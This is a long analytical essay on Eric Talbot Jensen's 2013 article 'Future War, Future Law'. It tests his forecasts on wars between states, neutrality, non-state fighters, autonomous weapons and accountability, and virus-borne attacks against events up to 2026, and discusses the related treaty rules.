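# Eric Talbot Jensen's "Future War, Future Law" and the case for adapting the law of armed conflict in advance

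## What the 2013 article argues and the law it starts from

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how warring parties may fight. States have mostly written these rules after the problems they address had arisen. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 followed the Second World War, and the two Additional Protocols of 1977 followed decades of lobbying by the Red Cross. In *Future War, Future Law* (2013), the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argued that states should try to do some of this work in advance by identifying where new weapons and new kinds of fighter will strain the rules.

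Jensen spent twenty years in the US Army, first as a cavalry officer and then as a military lawyer, and joined the law faculty of Brigham Young University in 2011, according to BYU Law's *Eric T. Jensen*. He was also one of the experts who worked on the Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of how existing international law applies to cyber warfare. The article is the text of a keynote address he gave on 5 February 2013 at a Minnesota Journal of International Law symposium on "the law of tomorrow's battlefields". The journal printed it that summer. It reads like a talk, moving quickly and raising more problems than it settles.

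### The rules in force

In a war between states, the law sorts people into combatants and civilians. Combatants are, broadly, the members of a state's armed forces. The enemy may attack them at any time because they belong to those forces, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. Lawyers call this status-based targeting. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a "direct part in hostilities". A shopkeeper who fires a rifle at a patrol becomes a lawful target because of what he is doing, which is called conduct-based targeting.

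Members of rebel or terrorist groups fit this scheme badly. Jensen notes that since 2001 lawyers have come to count members of organised armed groups among the civilians who lose protection by fighting, while the US government has insisted on a small in-between category of "unprivileged belligerents".

Jensen takes most of the rules on attacks from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on wars between states. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot at the edge of a town. Distinction allows an operation against the depot, which is a military objective, but forbids one against the townspeople. Discrimination forbids using a weapon that cannot be aimed at the depot or whose effects nobody can contain. Proportionality forbids the strike if the commander expects harm to civilians that would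 be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule on precautions, in Article 57, requires the commander to do everything feasible to check that the target is a depot, and to choose the weapon and method that will hurt the fewest civilians.

Many of the protective rules apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". An operation without violence may therefore fall outside those rules, which is why Jensen is so concerned about malware and engineered viruses.

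### The thesis and the grid

Jensen thinks it "likely" that the present law will be enough to regulate most future conflicts. He is concerned with the rest, in which technically advanced states or groups use means that the drafters of 1949 and 1977 never had in mind. He wants the international community to recognise the gaps in the law now and seek solutions before such conflicts arise.

A few months later, in *Resolving Cyber Issues Sets the State for Future Weapons*, Jensen took a position between lawyers who think current law can regulate cyber warfare unchanged and lawyers who want new law for it. He argued that the existing law is a solid foundation but that some of its principles will have to evolve. In the much longer *The Future of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2014) added the underlying historical claim that the law has always lagged behind the methods of war but that nothing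 in its nature makes the lag necessary.

The 2013 article sorts its material into a grid. Across the top run the places where people fight, the actors who do the fighting, and the means and methods they use. Down the side Jensen puts waning factors (features of war that are losing importance), waning law (the rules that depended on them), emerging factors and emerging law. "Waning" is milder than it sounds. He stresses that the principles remain binding and useful, and that they will wane only "as we currently know them". He comments on a selection of the entries, and the main ones are these:

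| | Places | Actors | Means and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waning factors | Fighting only where people can breathe; fixed borders; the supremacy of states; consent of the host state | Wars between state armies; the ability to tell who did what | Heat, blast and fragmentation; effects that stay within a known radius |
| Waning law | Separate rules for international and internal wars; declarations of war; neutrality | Combatant and civilian as categories; status-based targeting | "Armed conflict", "use of force" and proportionality as now understood; arms control |
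| Emerging factors | Fighting on the seabed, underground, in space and in cyberspace | Online communities, hacktivists, corporate armies, criminal enterprises, robots | Cyber operations, nanotechnology, viruses, weapons planted now and triggered later |
| Emerging law | Access to the global commons according to who is asking | Status and conduct merging; a revised idea of discrimination | Distinction and discrimination for weapons that spread; a duty to consider reuse |

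Jensen is cautious about prediction in general. He tells the audience that predicting the future is "not a promising line of work", and he expects many of them to disagree with his version of it. His individual forecasts are much bolder. He says corporate armies will "inevitably" join armed conflicts and a market in biological and genetic weapons will "undoubtedly" emerge. Given that confidence, it seems fair to judge the forecasts against what has happened since.

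### Are wars between states fading?

Jensen wrote that the vast majority of armed conflicts in recent decades had not been between states, that wars between states were becoming fewer, and that technology would make this pattern more pronounced. The columns on places and actors depend heavily on this premise. As evidence about past conflicts, Jensen cited Themnér and Wallensteen (2012), who counted 37 conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in 2011 in *Armed Conflicts, 1946–2011*.

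This was a common belief at the time. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described deaths from major organised violence in 2011–12 as historically low, though it noted rising tension between states in East Asia. The psychologist Steven Pinker was arguing in 2013 that wars were becoming rarer, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026).

Those figures and Jensen's both come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), there were eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year since the series begins in 1946. In *Conflict trends*, an overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Rustad (2026) describes several of them as latent border disputes that turned violent, and adds that the trend continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran.

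Jensen's description still holds if one counts wars, but not if one counts deaths. The programme recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, of which 57 were not wars between states. It recorded a further 75 conflicts in which no state took part. The direction he predicted was wrong, although the number of wars between states is small and the threshold of 25 deaths includes some short clashes. Uppsala University attributes at least 94,700 deaths in 2025 to the war between Russia and Ukraine, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths worldwide. That war still accounts for more than half of the total if one adds the roughly 14,500 people who died in fighting between non-state groups.

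Jensen still holds the premise, or something close to it. In *Emerging Technologies and Targeting During Armed Conflict*, Hofstetter and Jensen (2026) reuse the scheme of waning and emerging factors and still list constraints rooted in "state-centric conflict" among those losing relevance. They want to recalibrate existing norms and reject wholesale reform, which was roughly Jensen's position in 2013.

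### Places, borders and neutrality

Jensen observes that people have always fought in "breathable air" zones: on land, on the surface of the sea and, more recently, in the air above the land. Submarines are an exception that he does not address here. States divided most of these zones into sovereign territory, and the law of armed conflict grew up around that division. Because robots and miniaturisation remove the need for breathable air, he argues, future wars will spread to the seabed, underground, space and cyberspace, all at once and regardless of borders. He concedes that few of these areas had yet seen fighting and that "perhaps that will continue", but immediately adds that the temptation to militarise them will be irresistible.

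Jensen was largely right about the spread of fighting. Russia opened its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with a cyber operation against the Viasat satellite network, saboteurs blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines on the Baltic seabed that September, and Israel and Hamas have fought a long war in and over tunnels. His explanation is open to objection, though, because he treats the spread as a result of technology that the law must then catch up with. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, a more recent essay, puts the responsibility on the warring parties, who stretch the law under pressure until new spaces and new targets count as legitimate. On that view, some of the "gaps" are places where the law was working as intended.

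The forecast about borders has fared worse. Jensen thought that crossing a border to signal hostilities was becoming outdated and that people would come to see themselves less as Americans, Germans or Iranians and more as members of global movements. In 2022 Russian armoured columns crossed into Ukraine, and the two countries have fought over the position of a front line ever since. PRIO, the Oslo institute, also lists India and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, among the conflicts of 2025. Thailand and Cambodia are a useful test of the argument because their dispute over a border temple had already reached the level of armed conflict in 2011, the year of the data Jensen cited, as UCDP's *Government of Cambodia (Kampuchea)* shows.

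Some of the older formalities have decayed, as Jensen said. He called the declaration of war antiquated, and Russia called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". He also thought the split between the law of international wars and the less detailed law of internal ones was quickly becoming obsolete, and quoted the Yugoslavia tribunal's view that what is inhumane in one cannot be acceptable in the other. States have kept the split, but more situations now make it awkward. In 2025, DW reported, Israel was fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon and Iran and against the Houthis in Yemen. It therefore faced both states and armed groups in the same year, under rules that differ on paper.

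Jensen expected the law of neutrality to apply less and less as borders grew porous and states lost their monopoly on violence. He also reported that the Tallinn experts had struggled to fit it to cyber warfare. The traditional rule, which states codified at The Hague in 1907, bars a neutral government from supplying arms to either side. After 2022 the United States and most of Europe sent Ukraine artillery, tanks and missiles while maintaining that they were not parties to the war. Some lawyers defend this as "qualified neutrality", the doctrine that a state may favour the victim of an unlawful invasion. Switzerland kept to the traditional rule and refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

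So neutrality did weaken, but hardly for the reason Jensen gave. Governments in firm control of their own borders chose to help one state against another. The war was between two states, so the rule became relevant again, whereas a world of wars against stateless groups would have made it irrelevant.

Jensen suggests how the law might change in places where no state is sovereign. Treaties such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed bind only states, and he reasons that states will not agree to stay out of those areas if armed groups begin to operate there. He writes that laws "might form" that guarantee states access to the global commons and allow them to keep non-state actors out, with naval exclusion zones as a rough and legally doubtful precedent. He does not say who would count as a non-state actor, which matters because private companies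 own most of the satellites now in orbit, and Ukraine's army has relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites for its communications.

### Hackers, companies and cartels

Jensen begins his discussion of human actors with the difficulty of telling them apart. Non-state fighters seek anonymity because they would lose an open fight, and cyber operations let an attacker hide or pose as someone else. He therefore predicts that targeting by status will survive in only a "very limited number of circumstances" and that states will have to decide whom to target based on conduct. He took the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan as confirmation. When he discusses emerging law, he describes status and conduct as merging, so it is not quite clear whether he expects conduct to replace status or the line between them to blur.

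Both armies in Ukraine routinely use status-based targeting. They wear uniforms, and each may lawfully kill the other's soldiers even when those soldiers are sleeping in a dugout or driving a supply truck. Drone operators now pursue individual soldiers on that basis. Jensen generalised from two counter-insurgencies, and his forecast holds best for wars like those.

Jensen predicted the role of volunteers more accurately. He argued that social networks would let people across the world recruit, raise money, gather intelligence and plan attacks without state backing, and he cited the hacker collective Anonymous as an early case. Two days after the invasion, Ukraine's digital minister called for an "IT Army", and thousands of volunteers in many countries joined in attacks on Russian websites. They organized in the way Jensen described, but they did so in support of a state and at its government's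 request. Non-state actors also carried out cyber operations in the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, which Gary Corn examines in a two-part series for the Lieber Institute, *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War*.

Corporate armies have not developed as Jensen expected. He thought companies richer than their host countries would stop trusting local forces after attacks such as the militants' seizure of a BP gas complex in Algeria in January 2013. He noted that ExxonMobil in Indonesia and Talisman Energy in Sudan had already hired or controlled national troops. But the best-known private force of the following decade, Russia's Wagner Group, was funded by the state and fought for Russia in Ukraine, though its brief mutiny in 2023 fits his broader worry that states are losing control over the use of force.

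Jensen was closer to right about criminal enterprises. He cited an estimate of more than 100,000 armed fighters behind the Mexican drug trade, a force larger than the armies in most recent wars. Deaths in conflicts between non-state groups have fallen since 2020, partly because Mexican cartels have killed fewer of each other's members, but Rustad finds that the number of deaths remains well above the level before 2013. In September 2025 US forces began destroying boats whose crews the government identified as cartel members, and about a month later the government told Congress that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. These strikes target people for their membership in a group, which is the opposite of the shift Jensen foresaw.

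Robots appear in this part of the article too, as actors in their own right.

Jensen mostly raises questions about how the law should treat all these people. He asks whether, if thousands of hijacked computers cut off a general from his troops, the general's side may attack the computers' owners, some of whom know nothing about it, or the recreational hacker who wrote the malware. He also asks whether someone who passes on an attack plan from thousands of miles away becomes a target, as a messenger near the front would. He writes that individual distinction "may become a casualty" of the need to protect critical infrastructure from untraceable attacks. He offers this as a prediction about the pressure on states and does not say whether they should resist it. The commons regime is the only new arrangement he outlines for places or human actors, and he does not name a body that should draft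 it.

Several of these questions were less open than the article suggests. The Red Cross guidance on direct participation, which Jensen cites as a sign that the law needs updating, already treats passing on tactical information for a specific attack as direct participation. It also protects civilians who do not know that someone is using them. The guidance is not binding, and the United States disputes parts of it, but a military lawyer could start from it. The harder problem is identifying the participants. Jensen points out that the state under attack will have almost no way to tell in time which computers belong to willing participants and which belong to people who merely left them switched on, and a clearer definition of participation would not give the commander that information.

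## Autonomous weapons as actors on the battlefield

Robots are the only new actors on Jensen's list that are neither people nor groups of people. He gives them two short passages because another speaker at the symposium had just discussed them at length. An autonomous weapon system is usually defined as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons, was one of two documents from November 2012 that had set the terms of the discussion. It required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not define "appropriate". It did not ban fully autonomous weapons, although senior officials had to approve the more controversial kinds.

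In the same week, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could read human intentions. It gave the example of a frightened mother who runs after her children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier might understand the scene, while a robot might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

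Jensen was much closer to the Pentagon. He predicted that fully autonomous systems would "absolutely" reach the battlefield and eventually become the "predominant actors". Having been in combat himself, he believed that under proper control they would often respond more reliably than human senses and decisions allow. He said that robots are weapons but, to the extent that they become autonomous, "must also be considered as actors".

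Jensen never explains what calling autonomous weapons "actors" would change. A soldier may lawfully kill, can claim prisoner-of-war treatment, and can stand trial for war crimes. None of that makes sense for a robot, which the enemy may already destroy as a military objective. By the end of the second passage, Jensen himself puts "actors" in quotation marks. The label works best as shorthand for the worry that machines will take over decisions that the drafters of the rules expected people to make.

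The second passage concerns discrimination, the ban on attacks that nobody can aim or contain. Jensen argued that the law requires an attack to be discriminate but does not require a human to decide whether to carry it out. He cited Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent because it presumably acted on its own when it identified and attacked the computer controlling them. But people had chosen that target in advance and written its description into the code, so Stuxnet is a better precedent for a weapon sent after one known machine than for a robot that must judge whether strangers in a street are lawful targets. Jensen added that if the current interpretation of discrimination was "bothered" by such weapons, it might have to evolve.

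Jensen returned to the subject in his longer 2014 article, which used the military term "loop" to describe human control over a weapon. A human in the loop approves each attack, a human on the loop supervises the machine and can stop it, and a human out of the loop does neither. Jensen argued that machines may make fewer mistakes than people, and he predicted that states would not agree to a ban. He left open who would be responsible if a machine killed someone unlawfully.

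In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, recommended that each state suspend at least the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until there was an international framework for them. Newton (2015), in *Back to the Future*, opposed a pre-emptive ban for much the same reasons as Jensen. He expected some states to ignore a ban and thought well-tested autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the law.

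### Does the law require a human decision?

Jensen (2020) argued in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that existing law already lets a machine select and attack targets without human judgment, as long as it complies with the rules. He no longer suggested that the law might have to change to accommodate autonomous weapons. The article builds on a companion piece from earlier that year about the positions of states, and restates its main findings.

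Those positions differed widely. Germany and Greece thought the law required some human control over selecting and attacking targets. Britain preferred to consider human control across a weapon's whole life, from design to use, and said that direct human involvement in every action might be neither practical nor desirable. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon by hand, though he thought human control could help soldiers obey the law. Jensen agreed with Ney. He had been special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel in 2016–2017, before Ney held the post (Texas Tech University, 2024).

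Jensen inferred from this disagreement that no rule currently requires a human decision. He proposed that the law require autonomous weapons to achieve the "best application possible" of its rules, rather than the "best application humanly possible".

Disagreement among states shows that they have not adopted a new rule on human control. It is much weaker evidence of what the 1977 rules already mean, because states can be bound by a treaty while arguing about how to read it. Jensen therefore also needs support from the treaty's text, and most of his paper goes through Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which covers precautions.

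Article 57 first requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Jensen accepts that this duty covers machines, including driverless supply vehicles that might run someone over, and says that armed forces must design and use them with that care.

Jensen also considers the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On the duty to verify the target, he assumes that machines cannot yet match human judgment, but he finds nothing in the law that rules out a machine applying the principle of distinction adequately. He thinks the duty to choose the least harmful weapons and methods applies equally to any technology, whether a robot or a bow.

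Lawyers usually judge proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided, which seems to assume the commander is human. Jensen relies on Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the standard developed around human commanders but is not intrinsically tied to them.

An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack that becomes unlawful before launch. An autonomous weapon would therefore need to be able to stop in response to information from its operators or its own sensors. Jensen points out that nobody can recall a shell after firing it.

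The last duty requires an attacker choosing between several targets that offer a similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Jensen concedes that this decision "inherently requires judgment", but he thinks the rule favours autonomous weapons because they can loiter over an area, collect more information, and do not get tired or want revenge.

A state could lawfully use the weapon only if its legal review showed that the machine could do these things, and it would have to repeat the review if the machine kept learning in the field.

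The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which Jensen quotes, reads the same rules differently. It holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make "context-specific judgements", and that any AI they use must leave them able to do so. The wording of the rules gives this reading some support. In 1977 "those who plan or decide" could only have meant people, and it is hard for people to fulfil a duty to verify targets when they do not know which target the weapon will select.

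Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who objects that the legal terms are vague, perhaps on purpose, so that commanders can weigh the context and later defend their decisions by appealing to experience. A learning system, however, needs precisely labeled examples, which may be impossible to produce. Jensen replies that such technological and conceptual limits are not insurmountable legal obstacles.

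Engineers can test whether a system tells a tank from a bus because there is a right answer, but there is no agreed answer to how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth. It is therefore unclear what the "best application possible" of proportionality would be, except by comparison with what conscientious people decide. A defender of Jensen could plausibly reply that commanders already set limits on expected civilian harm before an operation, and that a machine could apply those limits. In that case a person has made the central judgment in advance, and the remaining disagreement is about how general that judgment may be and how long before the strike someone may make it.

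Human Rights Watch goes further than the ICRC. As *Command Responsibility* (2021) explains, opponents of these weapons argue that it is unethical to let a machine decide when to kill and that AI will never be able to comply with the law. The article also traces the idea of a legal requirement for "meaningful human control" to the debate over a ban.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disputes two arguments against autonomous weapons. Some critics hold that a combatant who kills must be able to suffer and to risk sacrifice. Others hold that machines cannot obey the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. Heller thinks both groups put too much weight on being human. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) concludes more narrowly that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use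 autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

Jensen and Heller have a better argument than those who say machines will never be able to tell a fighter from a farmer, because nobody can show today that it is impossible.

The claim that machines will make fewer mistakes is also unproven, and some lawyers reject the comparison itself. In a symposium on Heller's article, Bo (2025) disputes comparing machine error with human error and links errors by autonomous weapons to the problem of accountability. The two kinds of error differ in practice because a software flaw is present in every copy of the weapon, whereas an exhausted soldier who misreads a scene makes one mistake. Heller closed the symposium with a reply to his critics, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

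Jensen also appeals to the "present success" of autonomous weapons already in use, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, its land-based relative, and Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars. Sari (2026) points out that automated systems like the Phalanx have so far mostly engaged missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Their record is reassuring about the defence of ships, but it offers little guidance on the disputed case of a weapon that has to pick out fighters in a town.

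### Who answers for an unlawful killing?

Critics said that nobody could be held accountable for an unlawful attack if a machine selected the target. Jensen had left this question open in 2014, but in 2020 he replied that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" had always covered more people than the one pulling the trigger. At the conference that drafted the treaty containing that phrase, Switzerland complained that it might burden junior officers with their superiors' responsibility, but most delegations wanted a single provision to cover every situation, including close combat.

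Jensen illustrates the point with a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A targeting cell, which includes a lawyer, approves a target, and the details go into the computer of an F-16. The weather is bad, and the pilot never sees what the bomb will hit. The pilot has gathered no intelligence and made no legal assessment, and trusts the briefing, the aircraft and the weapon's guidance. Attacks like this are routine. Jensen concludes that responsibility is already spread across many people. He sees "no accountability gap" for autonomous weapons when the commanders who send them into battle are counted along with the people who develop, review and approve them.

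Ekelhof's scenario is not enough to support Jensen's argument. The pilot does not judge the target, but other people have judged that particular target before the flight. If a commander sends a weapon to hunt across an area for several hours, it may attack something that no person has assessed. It also stretches the ordinary meaning of "plan or decide upon" to apply it to an engineer who wrote the software years before the strike.

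Jensen cites Laura Dickinson, who recommends military inquiries, administrative sanctions and organisational reforms as a form of accountability. This is partly because most crimes require intent, so prosecutors may often be unable to use criminal law after an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon. Her reasoning comes close to conceding the accountability gap that worries the critics. Jensen also counts the weapon itself among those who execute attacks and bear responsibility, as though it were still one of the "actors" of 2013, but this does not help because no court could punish a weapon.

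Under Additional Protocol I, a state is also responsible for violations by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation, even if no one is convicted. *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), an essay on the ICRC's law blog, describes humans as the only accountable agents under the law of armed conflict and says responsibility for AI can fall on designers, programmers or the officer who ordered its use. But it adds that the responsibility at stake is "not only causal". Someone can be liable for a death without having made a decision about the person who died, and many opponents of autonomous weapons object to that.

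### The forecasts in late 2026

Jensen was right that autonomy would spread on the battlefield. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that their programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had killed someone on its own. In Ukraine both armies fit drones with software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the connection. Drones dominate that war, so "predominant actors" describes drones in general fairly well, but it hardly describes fully autonomous weapons, since a person still picks most of the targets.

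Human approval can also become a formality. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) cites Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, although the system had an error rate of around 10 per cent. The Israeli army disputes such accounts. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since it recommends targets and a person approved each attack. If the reports are accurate, they support Jensen's view that a human in the loop guarantees little, but they also count against his hope that machines would be more reliable than people.

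The Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09 in 2023 and kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". At the UN talks in Geneva in March 2026, its diplomats rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the same Lieber Institute essay, they also maintain that existing law requires human judgment in distinction, proportionality and precautions. If the essay is right, the United States now opposes a fixed threshold for human judgment but accepts that the law requires some. In 2020, Jensen relied on the American position to argue that the law does not require human judgment.

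In a recent dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted contract terms restricting fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". If Jensen's reading is correct, using a weapon that kills without human judgment can be lawful, and the main American safeguard is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

Jensen's prediction about a ban has held so far. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. By the middle of the treaty's review conference in November, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

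The conference ended without an agreement to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its legal status. A group of government experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

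Jensen was right about the outcome, but "states will not agree" is misleading because a large group of governments wants binding rules and a few powerful states can block them. The size of that group does not settle the legal argument either. Its members may think a new treaty would spell out what the law already requires, or they may want one because they agree with Jensen that the law does not yet impose those requirements.

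In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. The United States voted in favour, then opposed the following year's resolution. Such resolutions do not bind states, but they give supporters of a treaty another forum if the Geneva process fails. A treaty concluded outside Geneva would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

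China and the United States have discussed the question bilaterally. After their presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that commitment. "Involved" could mean approving each strike or only setting the limits of a mission, so Jensen could accept the commitment without changing his reading of the law. But if both governments began to treat human involvement as a legal duty, his argument from the lack of consensus would be much harder to make.

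## Viruses and malware that pass through civilians to reach one target

Jensen also considers weapons that pass through civilians on the way to their target. His example comes from a 2012 article in *The Atlantic* by Andrew Hessel, Marc Goodman and Steven Kotler. In their fictional scenario, an anonymous figure on the internet gets a virus to Samantha, a Harvard student, who swallows it without knowing what it is. She and her friends come down with something like flu, but the virus can kill only the President of the United States, who is due to speak on campus that week.

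In 2013 Jensen reversed the roles, so that the United States wants to kill an enemy leader and a covert operator spreads the virus among thousands of civilians to reach him. This version is the better test because the law of armed conflict applies only in an armed conflict, and a lone assassin who kills in peacetime commits murder. This analysis therefore assumes that the two countries are at war and that the leader is a lawful target.

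### Is infecting a carrier an attack?

Jensen has no doubt that the leader has suffered an attack, but he is less sure about a carrier who catches the virus and feels nothing. If infecting a carrier, or a thousand carriers, is not an "act of violence", the ban on indiscriminate attacks would not apply, nor would proportionality or most of the precautions in Article 57. Jensen applies the same reasoning to cyber operations that merely inconvenience people, which he thinks a commander might be allowed to aim at civilians. He does not welcome this result, and given the law's purpose, he doubts that such a narrow understanding of "attack" can last once the new weapons arrive.

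In the 2014 article, Jensen considered which protections would remain. Article 51 gives civilians general protection against "dangers arising from military operations", and the duty of constant care would still apply. He found neither reassuring, because the treaty does not define "dangers", which might not include flu-like symptoms, and the Red Cross commentary does not explain what "constant care" involves.

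Jensen could have made more of Article 48, which tells the parties to direct their "operations", not just their attacks, only against military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, conclude that distinction still governs operations below the level of an attack, with exceptions such as espionage and psychological operations. But their later worked example mentions only constant care and the special protections for things like hospitals, so the point is less settled than their conclusion suggests. If distinction does apply, the virus is hard to defend, because an operator who deliberately infects civilians to reach someone else is hardly directing the operation only against a military objective.

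Treating each infection as a separate act is also a problem. Under the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. A commander who releases the virus expects it to kill the leader, so by that test the release is an attack, and the thousands of infections are part of it.

In 2014, Jensen asked when the attack on the President takes place: when the sender dispatches the virus, when Samantha swallows it, when a carrier comes near the President, or only when the President falls ill. He reasoned that if the virus is like a landmine, the last answer is correct, and nobody would need to assess proportionality because the President's illness harms no one else. He thought the law could not be meant to allow this. Existing rules already prevent it, because proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects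 and Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The commander therefore has to make the assessment before releasing anything.

### Striking civilians, or only using them

If the release is an attack, it may violate Article 51(4)(c), which prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires, and which are therefore "of a nature to strike" military objectives and civilians without distinction. On one reading, the virus breaks this rule because it infects whoever comes near it. Jensen does not choose between this reading and another he thinks someone could argue equally well, that the virus never "strikes" the carriers because it merely uses or inconveniences them and kills only its target.

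The second reading fits the words better if the carriers come to no harm. But before releasing the virus, the commander would need good grounds to expect that a contagious illness would not seriously hurt any of several thousand people, some of them old or already sick. Such grounds would be hard to find, since nobody could lawfully test the virus on a population first. Without them, the expected illness and death would count in the proportionality assessment, and the first reading would also look stronger. Jensen remarks earlier in the article that a commander with such a virus could avoid the proportionality and distinction concerns that a missile raises, but his own later analysis shows that the virus can raise them too.

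Jensen also asks whether the President's guards may kill Samantha as she walks towards the hall. He thinks it unlikely that the Red Cross guidance on direct participation allows this, because she doesn't know she is helping the attackers. He considers whether the guards could claim to be targeting the virus, but admits that this would amount to targeting her. If infection alone made her a target, she might remain one for the rest of her life, and so might everyone who caught the virus from her. He also considers treating her as a target only once she plans to meet the President, but objects that no army could track her until then.

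Jensen's conclusion is right and could be firmer, since the guards can keep her out or cancel the speech. If her laptop were carrying malware instead, it would be less protected, because an object can become a military objective through its use, regardless of what its owner knows. Jensen points out that this could expose hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers to attack. He leaves open whether the virus's designer is a lawful target, particularly one who sells it without knowing whom the buyer wants to kill.

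### Stuxnet as the real case

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, is the closest thing to Jensen's virus that anyone has used. According to the figures he quotes, it infected about 100,000 computers, including more than 60,000 in Iran, 10,000 in Indonesia and 5,000 in India. It seems to have spread further than its makers wanted, but he reports that it did not harm the computers it only passed through.

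It is doubtful whether the law of armed conflict applied to Stuxnet. *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, noted significant hurdles to finding that an international armed conflict existed. Lawyers have therefore mostly asked whether Stuxnet would have been lawful in a war. Jensen reports that Richmond (2012), in *Evolving Battlefields*, concluded that it would have complied with the law despite spreading so widely.

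Patrick Lin, Fritz Allhoff and Neil Rowe, whom Jensen quotes at length, are more critical. They argue that malware often has to spread while searching for its target, with no safeguards for the civilians in its path. Stuxnet also forced people around the world to update their antivirus software, which was a real burden on nearly everyone. But proportionality weighs death, injury and damage to objects, and a software update is none of these. On the facts Jensen gives, Richmond's conclusion seems sound.

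The reasoning about malware does not carry over easily to the virus. Programmers can run malware on ordinary computers beforehand and see whether anything breaks, so they can have good reason to expect it to do no harm along the way. If they are wrong, the owner of an affected computer can usually wipe it.

### Who answers for the second use?

Unlike a bomb, which destroys itself when it goes off, malware stays on the machines it has infected, where the enemy or anyone else can find it, take it apart and build a new version. Jensen compares this to flying a stealth aircraft against Iraq and then landing it at an Iraqi airport for Saddam Hussein's scientists to study. Ralph Langner, the security expert who analysed Stuxnet, warned that its code was an excellent blueprint for others. Sussman (2017), in *The Reusable Bomb*, saw the problem as a reason to change the law of armed conflict, which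 she considered too narrow for such weapons.

Jensen asks what Article 57 requires of a commander when someone could re-engineer a weapon and turn it on civilians, and he offers three possibilities. It may forbid the commander to use any such weapon. It may require the commander to estimate how likely this is and weigh it in the decision. Or it may require the commander to do everything feasible to prevent re-engineering, without having to consider what would happen if the effort failed. Jensen says the law gives no clear answer and that the experts he has consulted differ widely.

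An outright prohibition would rule out nearly all malware, and it has little support in practice. Armies have never had to give up conventional weapons because others could reuse them, although fighters do reuse them. Insurgents in Iraq, for example, made roadside bombs out of old artillery shells. Jensen therefore slightly overstates the contrast between bombs and malware, even if copying code is much easier than salvaging shells.

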